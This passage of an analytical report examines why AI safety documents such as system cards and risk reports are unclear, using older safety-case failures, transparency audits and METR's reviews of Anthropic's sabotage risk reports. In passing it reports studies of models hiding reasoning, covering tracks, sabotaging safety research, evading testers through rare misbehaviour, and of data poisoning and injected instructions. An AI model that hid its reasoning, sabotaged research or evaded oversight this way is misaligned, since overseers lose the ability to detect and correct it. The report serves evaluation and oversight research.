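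The curse of knowledge may not explain the students' poor predictions, though. They hadn't written the leaflet and had no inside information about the drug. They also made mistakes in both directions, missing passages that confused readers and flagging passages that apparently didn't, whereas someone who only overestimated the leaflet's clarity would flag too little. The results look more like the ranking problem in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments, where people lacked good clues about what others would find difficult. A lack of clues would also explain why Schriver's students improved after reading transcripts of real readers, while a checklist of general qualities made no difference here.

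Developers who write system cards probably face both problems. They have to predict which passages will confuse auditors, which is hard even for trained outsiders, and they know facts that make every passage seem clearer to them. None of these studies measured how much that inside knowledge adds to the difficulty.

### Safety cases in older industries

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how that could have happened. It is the best-known account of a failed safety case.

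Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, again listed a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Some are faults of clarity. The documents were too long, used obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Others are faults of reasoning. The writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, described its decades-old design instead of its current state, and left out the people who flew and maintained it.

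Faults of reasoning seem to have mattered more than unclear writing in the Nimrod case. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage of the Review quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Haddon-Cave notes that the safety case never dealt with the lack of a fire-suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel could reach the hot pipe.

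The manufacturer, which had prepared the safety case, also deliberately didn't tell the customer that it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The curse of knowledge doesn't explain this under-disclosure.

The curse of knowledge also applies only when the writer knows more than the reader. Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew things about the aircraft's condition that the safety case's writers needed, but hardly any of them knew the document existed. AI developers, by contrast, usually know more than their auditors. Kelly (2011), a specialist in safety cases, points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and argues that developers should therefore state the assumptions behind their evidence.

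Unclear writing can still hide bad reasoning. A one-page list of each hazard's status would have made it hard for the customer to miss that 40% were open. Asking a reviewer to restate the argument is one way to tell unclear writing from bad reasoning. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the document is probably unclear. If the reviewer gets it right but still finds it unconvincing, clearer writing won't help.

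The Review also has limits as evidence. Wilkinson complains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a critic of safety cases gave this one famous failure too much weight. Haddon-Cave also knew which hazard had destroyed the aircraft, and experiments on hindsight bias suggest that this would make the warning signs look more obvious than they had been. The judgement that the safety case "missed obvious risks" therefore deserves some caution, although fuel next to very hot pipes is an obvious danger even without hindsight.

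Safety cases other than the Nimrod's have also been criticised. Haddon-Cave cites an earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster, in which witnesses called safety cases bureaucratic and criticised auditors for following paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that safety cases too often store evidence without connecting it to the claims. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in the template for AI cyber risk. The curse of knowledge could cause this fault, but so could an author's failure to work out how the evidence supports the claims.

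### Whether diagrams help reviewers

Many safety cases use diagrams to show how the evidence supports the claims. The most common method, Goal Structuring Notation, puts claims, arguments and evidence in boxes and joins them with arrows. Haddon-Cave has seen such diagrams stretch for yards, and he repeats Kelly's warning that complicated, colourful pictures can make both authors and readers overconfident.

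Experiments on related documents give mixed results on whether diagrams help readers. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Staron, Burden and Heldal found that 87 students understood a system's requirements better, and took no longer to do so, when the document included diagrams. These findings may be compatible, because the diagrams in the requirements experiment were part of a written document, whereas the icons had to convey most of the information in the table. Adding a diagram to a written argument may therefore help a company's readers, but replacing the text with a diagram may not.

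In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, Graydon examined the "context" box in assurance argument diagrams, which links a short phrase to details elsewhere. The standard definitions of the box allow several interpretations, so a reader might trust a claim that the author never meant to make. For example, a box reading "research configuration" could appear next to the claim "the model cannot help with a cyberattack". One reader might think the claim holds only in that configuration, while another might take the box as background on how the developer ran the test and assume that the claim covers the public product.

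Diagrams might also affect how authors reason. The software company BlackBerry QNX cites some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation encourages confirmation bias, because an author starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. If so, a clear diagram could make a one-sided argument easier to follow.

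Reviewers can also understand an argument without noticing a flaw in it. Researchers could test whether they notice by removing one necessary step from a safety case, giving reviewers the same argument as text, a table or a diagram, and counting how many spot the gap. The experiments on icons and requirements didn't do this. Regulators in several British industries require safety cases, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified them with theory and plausible common-sense arguments.

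### Comparing the settings

The professions differ from each other, and from AI developers writing safety documentation, in ways that probably affect how often readers misunderstand and how much harm that causes.

| Setting | Reader's expertise | Chance to ask questions | Cost of a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient handover | Similar to the speaker's | Immediate | Harm to a patient |
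| Contract | From expert lawyers to clients with no legal training | Usually before signing | Money or legal rights |
| Medicine leaflet | Often none | Only by asking a doctor or pharmacist | Wrong use of a drug |
| Nimrod safety case | A military customer with a technical adviser | At meetings | Loss of an aircraft and its crew |
| System card, embedded evaluator | Often similar to the developer's | Over weeks | Wrong judgement about a serious risk |
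| System card, public reader | Varies widely | Little or none | A risk that outsiders fail to challenge |

Of these cases, the handover between doctors is the closest to an embedded evaluator's situation. The receiving doctor had the right training, could ask questions and had good reason to pay attention, but the two doctors still often disagreed about what mattered. The Nimrod's customer could also ask questions, but accepted the safety case during a slide presentation. Before signing off, an evaluator can write down how they understand a safety claim and have the developer correct it, which doesn't require knowing what to ask.

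A public reader of a system card has less chance to correct a mistake than the doctors had, and may know less about the field. That makes misunderstanding more likely, but these studies don't show by how much. Researchers measured different things in each profession, and no study varied only the reader's expertise or only the chance to ask questions.

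## Audits of what published AI documentation leaves out

Several research groups have checked model cards, system cards and similar documents against lists of what they should contain. These audits can show that a fact is missing, but not what the document's writer thought readers already knew.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer than the other audits to showing how developers see their own documentation, because its researchers tell each company what they couldn't find and the company can respond.

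### What the audits found

Safety claims seem to be especially hard for readers to check. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, ICML 2026) rated how well AI documents supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests other organisations' models. Developers didn't write the HELM reports, so the percentages cover more than developers' own documentation.

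The 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found formal, agent-specific safety documents for only four.

Published AI documentation tends to cover how a model works more fully than how it might cause harm. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, with each grade settled by majority vote. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were each worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 points per topic across all 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. These exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text describes a checklist of 23 items, while its table lists 36.

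Mamirov and colleagues also looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance measures, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. A 2024 study of about 32,000 model cards had already found a similar pattern, with developers filling in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least.

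The largest recent audit of developers' own reports covers social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on seven topics:

| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
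| 1 | A vague mention, such as "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result, but little about how the developer obtained it |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They gave a developer 0 for any topic it ignored, but they found outside evaluations by searching for work on each topic, so the comparison mostly excludes outsiders who ignored that topic.

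The curse of knowledge seems most likely to matter at the step from 2 to 3. A developer who ran a test knows the prompts, settings and model version, and may not notice that the text gives only a percentage. But the average is 0.72, so most reports fall short well before that step. They usually lack a concrete result, which no reader could be expected to fill in.

Some companies used to report more. Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, scored 3 on five of the seven topics, while Gemini 2.5 scored 3 only on privacy. Meta scored 3 on bias for its first three language models in the study and no more than 1 for the next four. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who mostly attributed such gaps to priorities and a lack of good tests. A company that once explained its bias tests in full presumably knew that readers needed the explanation, so the curse of knowledge doesn't explain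 the decline well.

None of these scores measures how good the tests were, and a company could describe a useless test in full detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

### How companies answered the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. These cover topics such as training data, risk tests, safeguards and how people use the model. Two researchers independently decide whether a company has disclosed enough to earn each point. They then send the company its scores with their reasons, and the company can object or add information.

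*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* first appeared in 2023. The later editions are *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
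| Agreement between the two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Scores contested or disclosures updated, per company | 8.75 (8 companies) | – | 18.9 |
| Average gain from the exchange (points) | 1.25 (8 companies) | – | 9.71 |
| Average final score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The agreement rates compare one outside scorer with another, not outsiders with the company. The two rows below them concern the company's own view.

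The 2023 exchange is the cleanest comparison because companies could object only by pointing to information that was already public. In effect, a company that objected was claiming that it had disclosed the information and that the outsiders had missed or misjudged it. Eight companies contested a total of 70 scores and gained about 10 points, or one for every seven objections. In the remaining cases, the outsiders heard the company's argument and still considered its disclosure insufficient.

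The rebuttals suggest that companies overestimated how clear their documentation was, but they often showed that a company had misunderstood what an indicator required. Companies also had an obvious reason to argue for a higher score. The average company contested only about one in seven of the more than 60 points it had missed, so companies apparently accepted that they hadn't disclosed most of what the Index covered.

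Companies also sometimes underrated their own documents. Bommasani and colleagues mention that in 2023 the researchers found information in companies' documents that the companies themselves didn't think met the standard. A general tendency to overrate one's own documents wouldn't produce this.

In 2024 the companies filled in a report on all 100 indicators themselves. This led them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. They disclosed the most new information about the human labour behind training data, largely because several companies stated for the first time that they used no outside labour. These companies seem to have had little to lose by saying so earlier.

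A company that hires no outside workers might not say so in its documentation because it assumes readers will take silence as a no, or because it didn't occur to the company that anyone wanted to know. Only the first is the curse of knowledge as defined here, since the second is a mistake about what readers want rather than what they know. Asking the company directly whether it hires outside workers fixes either problem.

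The Index's scorers refuse to fill in such gaps. For example, a company has to state who owns the computers it trained its model on, even if it considers the answer too obvious to mention. Bommasani and colleagues adopted this rule so that anyone could repeat the scoring and get the same result. A missing point therefore doesn't prove that readers were in doubt, because some may have guessed correctly.

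By 2025 the Index had replaced or changed most of its indicators and made several stricter, so the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 doesn't measure a change in openness alone. After seeing their first scores, companies on average clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, so about half of the updates earned a point.

Before the exchange, the average company scored about 31 out of 100. It gained about 10 points after the researchers explained what they couldn't find. If companies had left gaps mainly because they misjudged how clear their documentation was, they should have closed many more once they knew where the gaps were.

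The 10 recovered points are only a rough guide to how many gaps came from misjudged clarity. Some companies will have released new facts to improve their score, which would make the number too high. Others may have wanted to clarify something but failed to get permission by the first reply deadline, which was one week. For the six companies that hadn't submitted a report, some corrections presumably addressed things the researchers had missed. A few changes also came from the researchers applying their standards more consistently.

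The Index could measure overestimation more directly if each company predicted, before seeing any scores, which of its answers the scorers would accept. A company that expected to pass on 60 of the 100 indicators and passed on 31 would have overestimated by 29 percentage points. The researchers already collect everything else they would need, although a scorer accepting an answer isn't quite the same as a reader understanding it.

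### Two companies' answers

The published reports show what companies wrote and why the scorers rejected it. The first 20 questions concern training data. Google earned 5 of those 20 points in the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the Index, and OpenAI earned 1 in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

| First 20 questions (training data) | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
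| Point awarded | 5 | 1 |
| Company withheld the information or gave none | 9 | 15 |
| Company gave an answer that the scorers found unclear or insufficient | 6 | 4 |

Most of the missing points are therefore refusals or blanks. Google often cited security as its reason. The other 10 are more relevant to the curse of knowledge, because the company gave an answer that outsiders judged inadequate. Training data is a sensitive subject, so the share of refusals may be lower for other topics.

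One of these questions asked how the company acquires data. Google replied that it used most of the methods on the Index's list and introduced its description with "for example". The scorers didn't award the point because they couldn't tell whether the description was complete. Only someone who already knows all the methods Google uses can tell whether the examples cover them.

When asked which methods it uses to process its data, OpenAI cited a sentence about "rigorous filtering" from the system card for its o3 model. The scorers found nothing substantive in it. An engineer who built the filters might picture every step on reading that phrase, but an outsider learns only that OpenAI filters its data and considers the filtering rigorous.

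The curse of knowledge could have produced both answers in a first draft. It explains less well why they are still in the published reports, which were finalized after the scorers had given their reasons. Google could have replaced "for example" with a complete list, or written that the list was complete. It may have preferred to stay vague, or the people who answered may not have had permission to say more.

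Auditors could test whether an omission was a misjudgement by explaining it clearly to the company. It may well have been one if the company fixes it right away, but it more likely has another cause if the company doesn't fix it.

### Whether longer documents help

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 was one or two pages long. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 had about 40 pages in March 2024, its system card for Claude 4 had about 120 in May 2025, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had more than 200 in February 2026.

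Growth hasn't been even across companies or topics. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the introduction and the section on data and training together take up less than a page. Both start on page 3, as does the section on safety tests that follows them. Because the document updates an earlier card, comparing its length with a full card's would be misleading, and a reader may need both to understand the newer model.

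Anthropic's score on the Transparency Index fell 5 points between the 2024 edition, which assessed Claude 3, and the 2025 edition, which assessed Claude 4, even though the newer model's card was longer. The drop doesn't show that the longer card was worse, because the questions had become harder and Anthropic didn't submit its own report in 2025. Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safeguards built into the model and 60% of those for risks, but none for computing power or the properties of its training data.

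They can also make a fact harder to find. The chance that an auditor learns something from a document is

$$P(\text{auditor learns it}) = P(\text{stated}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{stated})$$

An auditor can learn less from a longer card than from a short one if the facts in it are harder to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short card states half of the facts an auditor needs and the auditor finds 90% of those. The auditor learns 45% of the needed facts. If a longer card states 80% of them but the auditor finds only half of those, the auditor learns 40%. A writer could easily overlook this difficulty because they know which page each fact is on.

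The 2025 Index shows that even experts miss published information. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers spent weeks searching websites, model cards and papers for relevant disclosures, and an AI agent separately searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on 8. The companies had published the information the researchers missed, so they would reasonably have counted it as disclosed.

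Wan and colleagues think the agent did worse when the answer required a close reading of a few documents, and better when the information was scattered across many. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could rule out. An auditor could therefore use an AI model to search long documents, but someone would still have to check the results. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on scores that language models produced alone, such as those in the Atlas.

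Inconsistent headings add to the problem. Mamirov and colleagues counted 97 different section names for information about how to use a model and 52 for evaluation. An auditor who searches for one name may miss a section that uses another.

### Which gaps a writer might think obvious

The omissions these audits found differ in how obvious the missing fact might seem to the documentation's writer and in how much the company would lose by revealing it. The ratings in this table are judgements, since no auditor asked the writers.

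| Missing information | Might it seem obvious to the writer? | Cost of revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of a test, such as whether safeguards were on | Yes | Usually low |
| Whether a list of methods is complete | Yes | Low if it is complete, otherwise varies |
| That the company doesn't do something | Yes | Low |
| Who owns the computers | Yes | Usually low |
| Code and prompts for repeating a safety test | Partly | Work to prepare, and some prompts may be dangerous |
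| Overlap between training data and test questions | No | Work to measure, and may cast doubt on good scores |
| Sources of training data | No | Possible lawsuits and help for competitors |
| Bad results | No | Damage to reputation |
| Energy used in another company's data centre | No | The developer may not know |

The first four rows are the best places to look for the curse of knowledge. But the Index wasn't designed to compare facts by how hard they are to disclose, and most of its lowest scores in 2025 were on topics that are hard to disclose. Companies earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power, but 69% for their rules on acceptable use, which they have to publish for customers anyway.

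IBM earned 95 of the 100 points, including every point on training data and computing power, so at least one company could afford to disclose these facts. But IBM builds models mainly for businesses and may face different pressures from a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so its example doesn't establish whether cost explains other companies' omissions.

For some omissions, it is hard to tell whether developers withheld information or thought they had published enough. No company in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test the model. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. A developer that had found no overlap would have good reason to say so, which suggests that most either hadn't measured it or didn't like the result. No company published the code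 and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of the model's safeguards, either. In that case, an engineer might have thought a summary was enough.

Missing or late documents belong in a separate group, because a company can't overestimate how clear a document is to auditors if it hasn't published it. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available, and that an AI governance expert called the card "meager".

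These audits also cover only public documents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A developer may therefore have given a regulator or contracted evaluator a fact that is missing from the system card, and the card's writer may have left it out because the most important reader already had it.

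## Interviews with writers and readers, and reports by outside reviewers

Unlike auditors who only read published documents, interviewers can ask developers why a fact is missing. Reviews of a developer's drafts are even more useful, because some reviewers publish what they couldn't follow and what the developer then changed. Developers mostly attribute gaps to cost and incentives, and reviewers object to weak reasoning far more often than to unclear writing. But a few of the reviewers' points concern facts that the developer could have added in a few words and had no obvious reason to hide. These omissions are the best candidates so far for real cases of the curse of knowledge in AI safety documents.

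### What developers and readers have said in interviews

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people at companies and non-profits that develop AI models. They asked why developers do or don't test for social impacts and report the results. Each interview took about half an hour. The researchers chose people directly involved in development, evaluation or governance, and didn't intend them to be a representative sample.

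Many of the answers were about incentives. One company employee said developers often run these tests only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Other obstacles were practical. One non-profit developer lacked the staff, and another found it hard to work out the environmental cost of its electricity because it rented computers from firms that wouldn't reveal where their data centres were.

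None of the interviewees quoted in the results said they had left something out because readers would already know it. This is weaker evidence against the curse of knowledge than it sounds, because the researchers wanted to learn about motives, obstacles and attitudes, not about what readers understand. Developers under the curse of knowledge also don't notice the gaps in what they write. If they think a system card makes it obvious that the safeguards were off, they won't mention this when an interviewer asks what the company leaves out.

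One interviewee described a related mistake, saying that companies concentrate on toxic output because corporate risk managers understand that kind of harm, whereas bias and unequal performance aren't "immediately obvious to companies". Such a company misjudges what is important rather than what its readers know, and would leave the same facts out of a document written for its own staff.

The 2022 study *Interactive Model Cards* came closer to asking for predictions about readers. The researchers showed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics a model card for a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The specialists considered the card's strengths and weaknesses for themselves and then for an analyst without their training. One expected a layperson to be confused by terms such as "precision" and "recall", which describe how often a classifier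 is right. Another thought people without training wouldn't know what to ask about the model or its data. A third said even well-formatted definitions wouldn't help much unless the card also explained why the results mattered.

These specialists hardly overestimated the card's clarity, but they had advantages that a developer checking their own card just before a release lacks. They were judging someone else's card, the researchers had asked them to think about a non-expert, and four of the ten had never come across model cards before.

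The researchers then interviewed non-expert analysts about an interactive version of the card, so they spoke both to specialists who had imagined non-expert readers and to actual non-experts. But they aimed to develop design guidelines, not to check the specialists' predictions against what the non-experts understood.

While choosing the example card, the researchers also ran into a problem that system cards share. The program was technically three models: a general language model, a smaller model derived from it, and a version adjusted to classify sentences. They were unsure how much the card should explain about the first two. Someone who built the series may recall everything relevant about an earlier model from its name, but a reader who starts with the newest card has only the name.

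### What METR asked Anthropic

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from one reviewer, METR, which has reviewed several risk reports by one developer, Anthropic, and published lists of its objections. METR's staff had non-public material and could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel, so they probably found the reports clearer than a regulator would. Anthropic also agreed to the reviews and their publication, which companies with worse documents may be less willing to do.

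Three of the reviews, all by METR, list their points one by one. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might, acting on its own, contribute to a catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers whether Opus 4.6 could automate dangerous kinds of research.

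METR labels each point as a matter of either "analytical rigor" (whether the reasoning supports the claim) or "adequacy of information" (whether the evidence is clearly presented, and whether a little more of it would help). Counting the labels gives this:

| Anthropic document | Points in METR's review | About reasoning | About information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 (final version) | 12 | 10 | 2 |
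| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 (first version) | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| Section on automated research (first version) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 39 | 8 |

In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR found the information sufficient for every major claim where it rated the information, so its main complaint was about Anthropic's arguments.

But the labels don't separate clear writing from unclear writing very well. "Adequacy of information" covers both results that Anthropic explained badly and results it left out, and METR filed some unclear passages under reasoning. In about a dozen of the 47 points, METR asks Anthropic to spell something out, though which points count is debatable.

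One of these concerned the word "complex". In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. It gave examples, such as secretly sabotaging an experiment, but METR couldn't tell exactly how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply. This mattered because METR suspected the model could hide simpler kinds of reasoning. METR suggested that Anthropic specify how long a task would have to be.

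Researchers who work with a model every day may share a fairly definite idea of what counts as complex for it and forget that outsiders don't. Or they may never have settled on a boundary, and would have to decide what they mean before they could write it more clearly. A company could find out which by having two of the writers and some auditors separately sort a list of tasks into simple and complex. If the writers agree with each other but not with the auditors, they have probably left out something they both know. If the writers disagree with each other, "complex" is vague even to insiders.

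In the same review, METR also couldn't see how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data (planting harmful examples in it). That difficulty depends on which precautions the company takes. Anthropic's staff know many of them and could easily have had them in mind while writing. But a company also has good reason not to describe its defences publicly.

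In the first 2026 review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. It said the reasoning behind two sentences was "not spelled out". In one, Anthropic claimed that poisoned data would "struggle to compete with ordinary training" if there was any significant amount of clean data. METR didn't think this was obviously true. A specialist might leave out the argument because the claim seems too familiar to need one, and the curse of knowledge predicts this kind of omission.

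The most convincing example involves a test called Subversion Strategy, which measures whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never catch it. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "clearly under-elicited", meaning that the test hadn't brought out what the model could do, and that it therefore had little confidence in the results. METR asked how well the model had done. Anthropic replied that its performance was low and added information to the report that satisfied METR.

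To someone who has seen the results, "under-elicited" implies a low score, but an outsider can only guess that. Anthropic added the score within three weeks, so it probably hadn't been trying to keep it secret. But it might have left the score out because it thought an unreliable result wasn't worth reporting, rather than because it misjudged what readers knew.

Clearer writing couldn't have answered some other questions. When METR asked about a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, Anthropic said privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's score and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults.

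In the 2025 review, METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that nothing in training had penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had been wrong about its own model, so the mistake did not come from knowing more than its reviewers.

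A checklist like this is still a good way to find facts that a writer thought too obvious to mention. The reader lists their assumptions and the developer only has to say whether each is true, so neither has to guess which sentence the other has misunderstood.

Anthropic changed a good deal in response to these reviews. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, METR dropped 9 of its 26 points.

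The points METR dropped were disproportionately about clarity. By a rough sorting, six of the 26 concerned a definition, a step in an argument or a result that Anthropic had referred to but not stated. METR dropped five of those six, but only four of the other 20. This could be because Anthropic hadn't realised what was missing and was happy to add it, or because adding a sentence is easier than running a new experiment. Anthropic may also have deleted some of the disputed sentences instead of explaining them.

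METR's questions helped METR more than they helped the public. METR considered three points settled by private correspondence, but it listed only one of them as resolved by the revised report. A reader with either of the other two questions would still have had no answer. The public also got the revisions later than METR, which received the revised report on 3 March. When METR (2026) published its findings on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble that version.

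Reviewers' own writing can also benefit from feedback. Before Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of a later risk report, they made small wording changes and some clarifications in response to Anthropic's feedback, but their conclusions did not change.

### How one sentence changed

METR's objections to a sentence about a staff survey show how several kinds of omission can occur together. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out tasks). Anthropic summarised the result in its February 2026 risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

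METR compared this with the model's system card, which gave the first round of answers. In that round, three employees said that such a replacement was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five people and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had counted this person as a no because it thought they were "clearly answering something different". METR considered the published sentence inaccurate. It proposed saying instead that one participant hadn't directly answered, and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

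METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote two versions of its review, one assessing the original text and one anticipating the corrections. METR recommends the first to readers because it covers the report as METR received it.

The missing answer was a problem of accuracy rather than clarity, because the count was wrong. An auditor could have understood the original sentence perfectly and still been misled. Anthropic's staff had seen the exchange with the employee and may have been so sure what the person meant that they reported their interpretation as an answer.

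The 50% figure is closer to an example of the curse of knowledge. The lowest option in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Anyone who had seen the questionnaire would know this, but a reader told only that nobody believed the model met the threshold might picture 16 people who were nearly certain it didn't. METR thought the survey should have offered a lower option, such as less than 1%, so describing the results better would have fixed only part of the problem.

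The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but METR also noticed that the report left out the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. A writer who remembered the questionnaire could easily read the sentence as if the word were there. Restoring the word would not reveal anything confidential or noticeably lengthen the report.

But all three faults made the model look safer. If writers were only misjudging what readers knew, some of their omissions should make a model look more dangerous than it is. Three faults in one passage are too few to establish a pattern, and a person summarising a survey meant to rule something out may lean towards that conclusion without intending to. Someone could check a larger set of corrections to see how many weakened the developer's case. If nearly all did, wishful thinking or self-interest would explain the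 faults better than the curse of knowledge.

### Accurate statements that may still mislead

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

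To someone who knows the number 1.97, "not yet by a factor of 2" naturally means "almost twice as fast". An outsider might just as well think of 1.3. Suppose that outsiders' average guess is 1.5 and that Anthropic's staff expect them to guess 1.9. With these invented guesses, the bias index would be

$$w = \frac{1.9 - 1.5}{1.97 - 1.5} \approx 0.85$$

Nobody seems to have asked the writers or the readers, although it would take only one question for each group. A company might also prefer wording that stays on the reassuring side of a round number. The index would show whether staff knew what outsiders would conclude, but it couldn't distinguish that preference from indifference to the reader.

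Insiders also found the evidence hard to interpret. In its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR says that much of the evidence it saw but couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. When experts are this unsure, a confident sentence may be easy to understand but still mislead readers.

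Headings and labels can have a similar effect. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported tests of whether GPT-4o could change people's opinions. OpenAI scored the model "Medium" for persuasion, then explained in the text below that its written messages had only marginally crossed from low into medium risk and that its voice was low risk. Samadi argues that readers are more likely to remember and repeat the label than the qualifications.

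Samadi also warns that readers may credit the model itself with safety that comes from its safeguards, and recommends stating a test's conditions next to the claim the test supports. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a close reading of the documents, not on tests of what readers concluded from them.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, similarly criticizes Anthropic for reporting declines in safety with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's card included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions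 hidden in its input and at handling the risk of self-harm. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic included these results in the card, where an auditor who reads all of it can find them. Whoever wrote the headline presumably knew about the results and may have read the headline with the qualifications in mind, but would also have had an ordinary reason to put good news first. The criticism is about emphasis, and a company could test it by asking some readers about the model's safety after they read only the headline and others after they read the full section.

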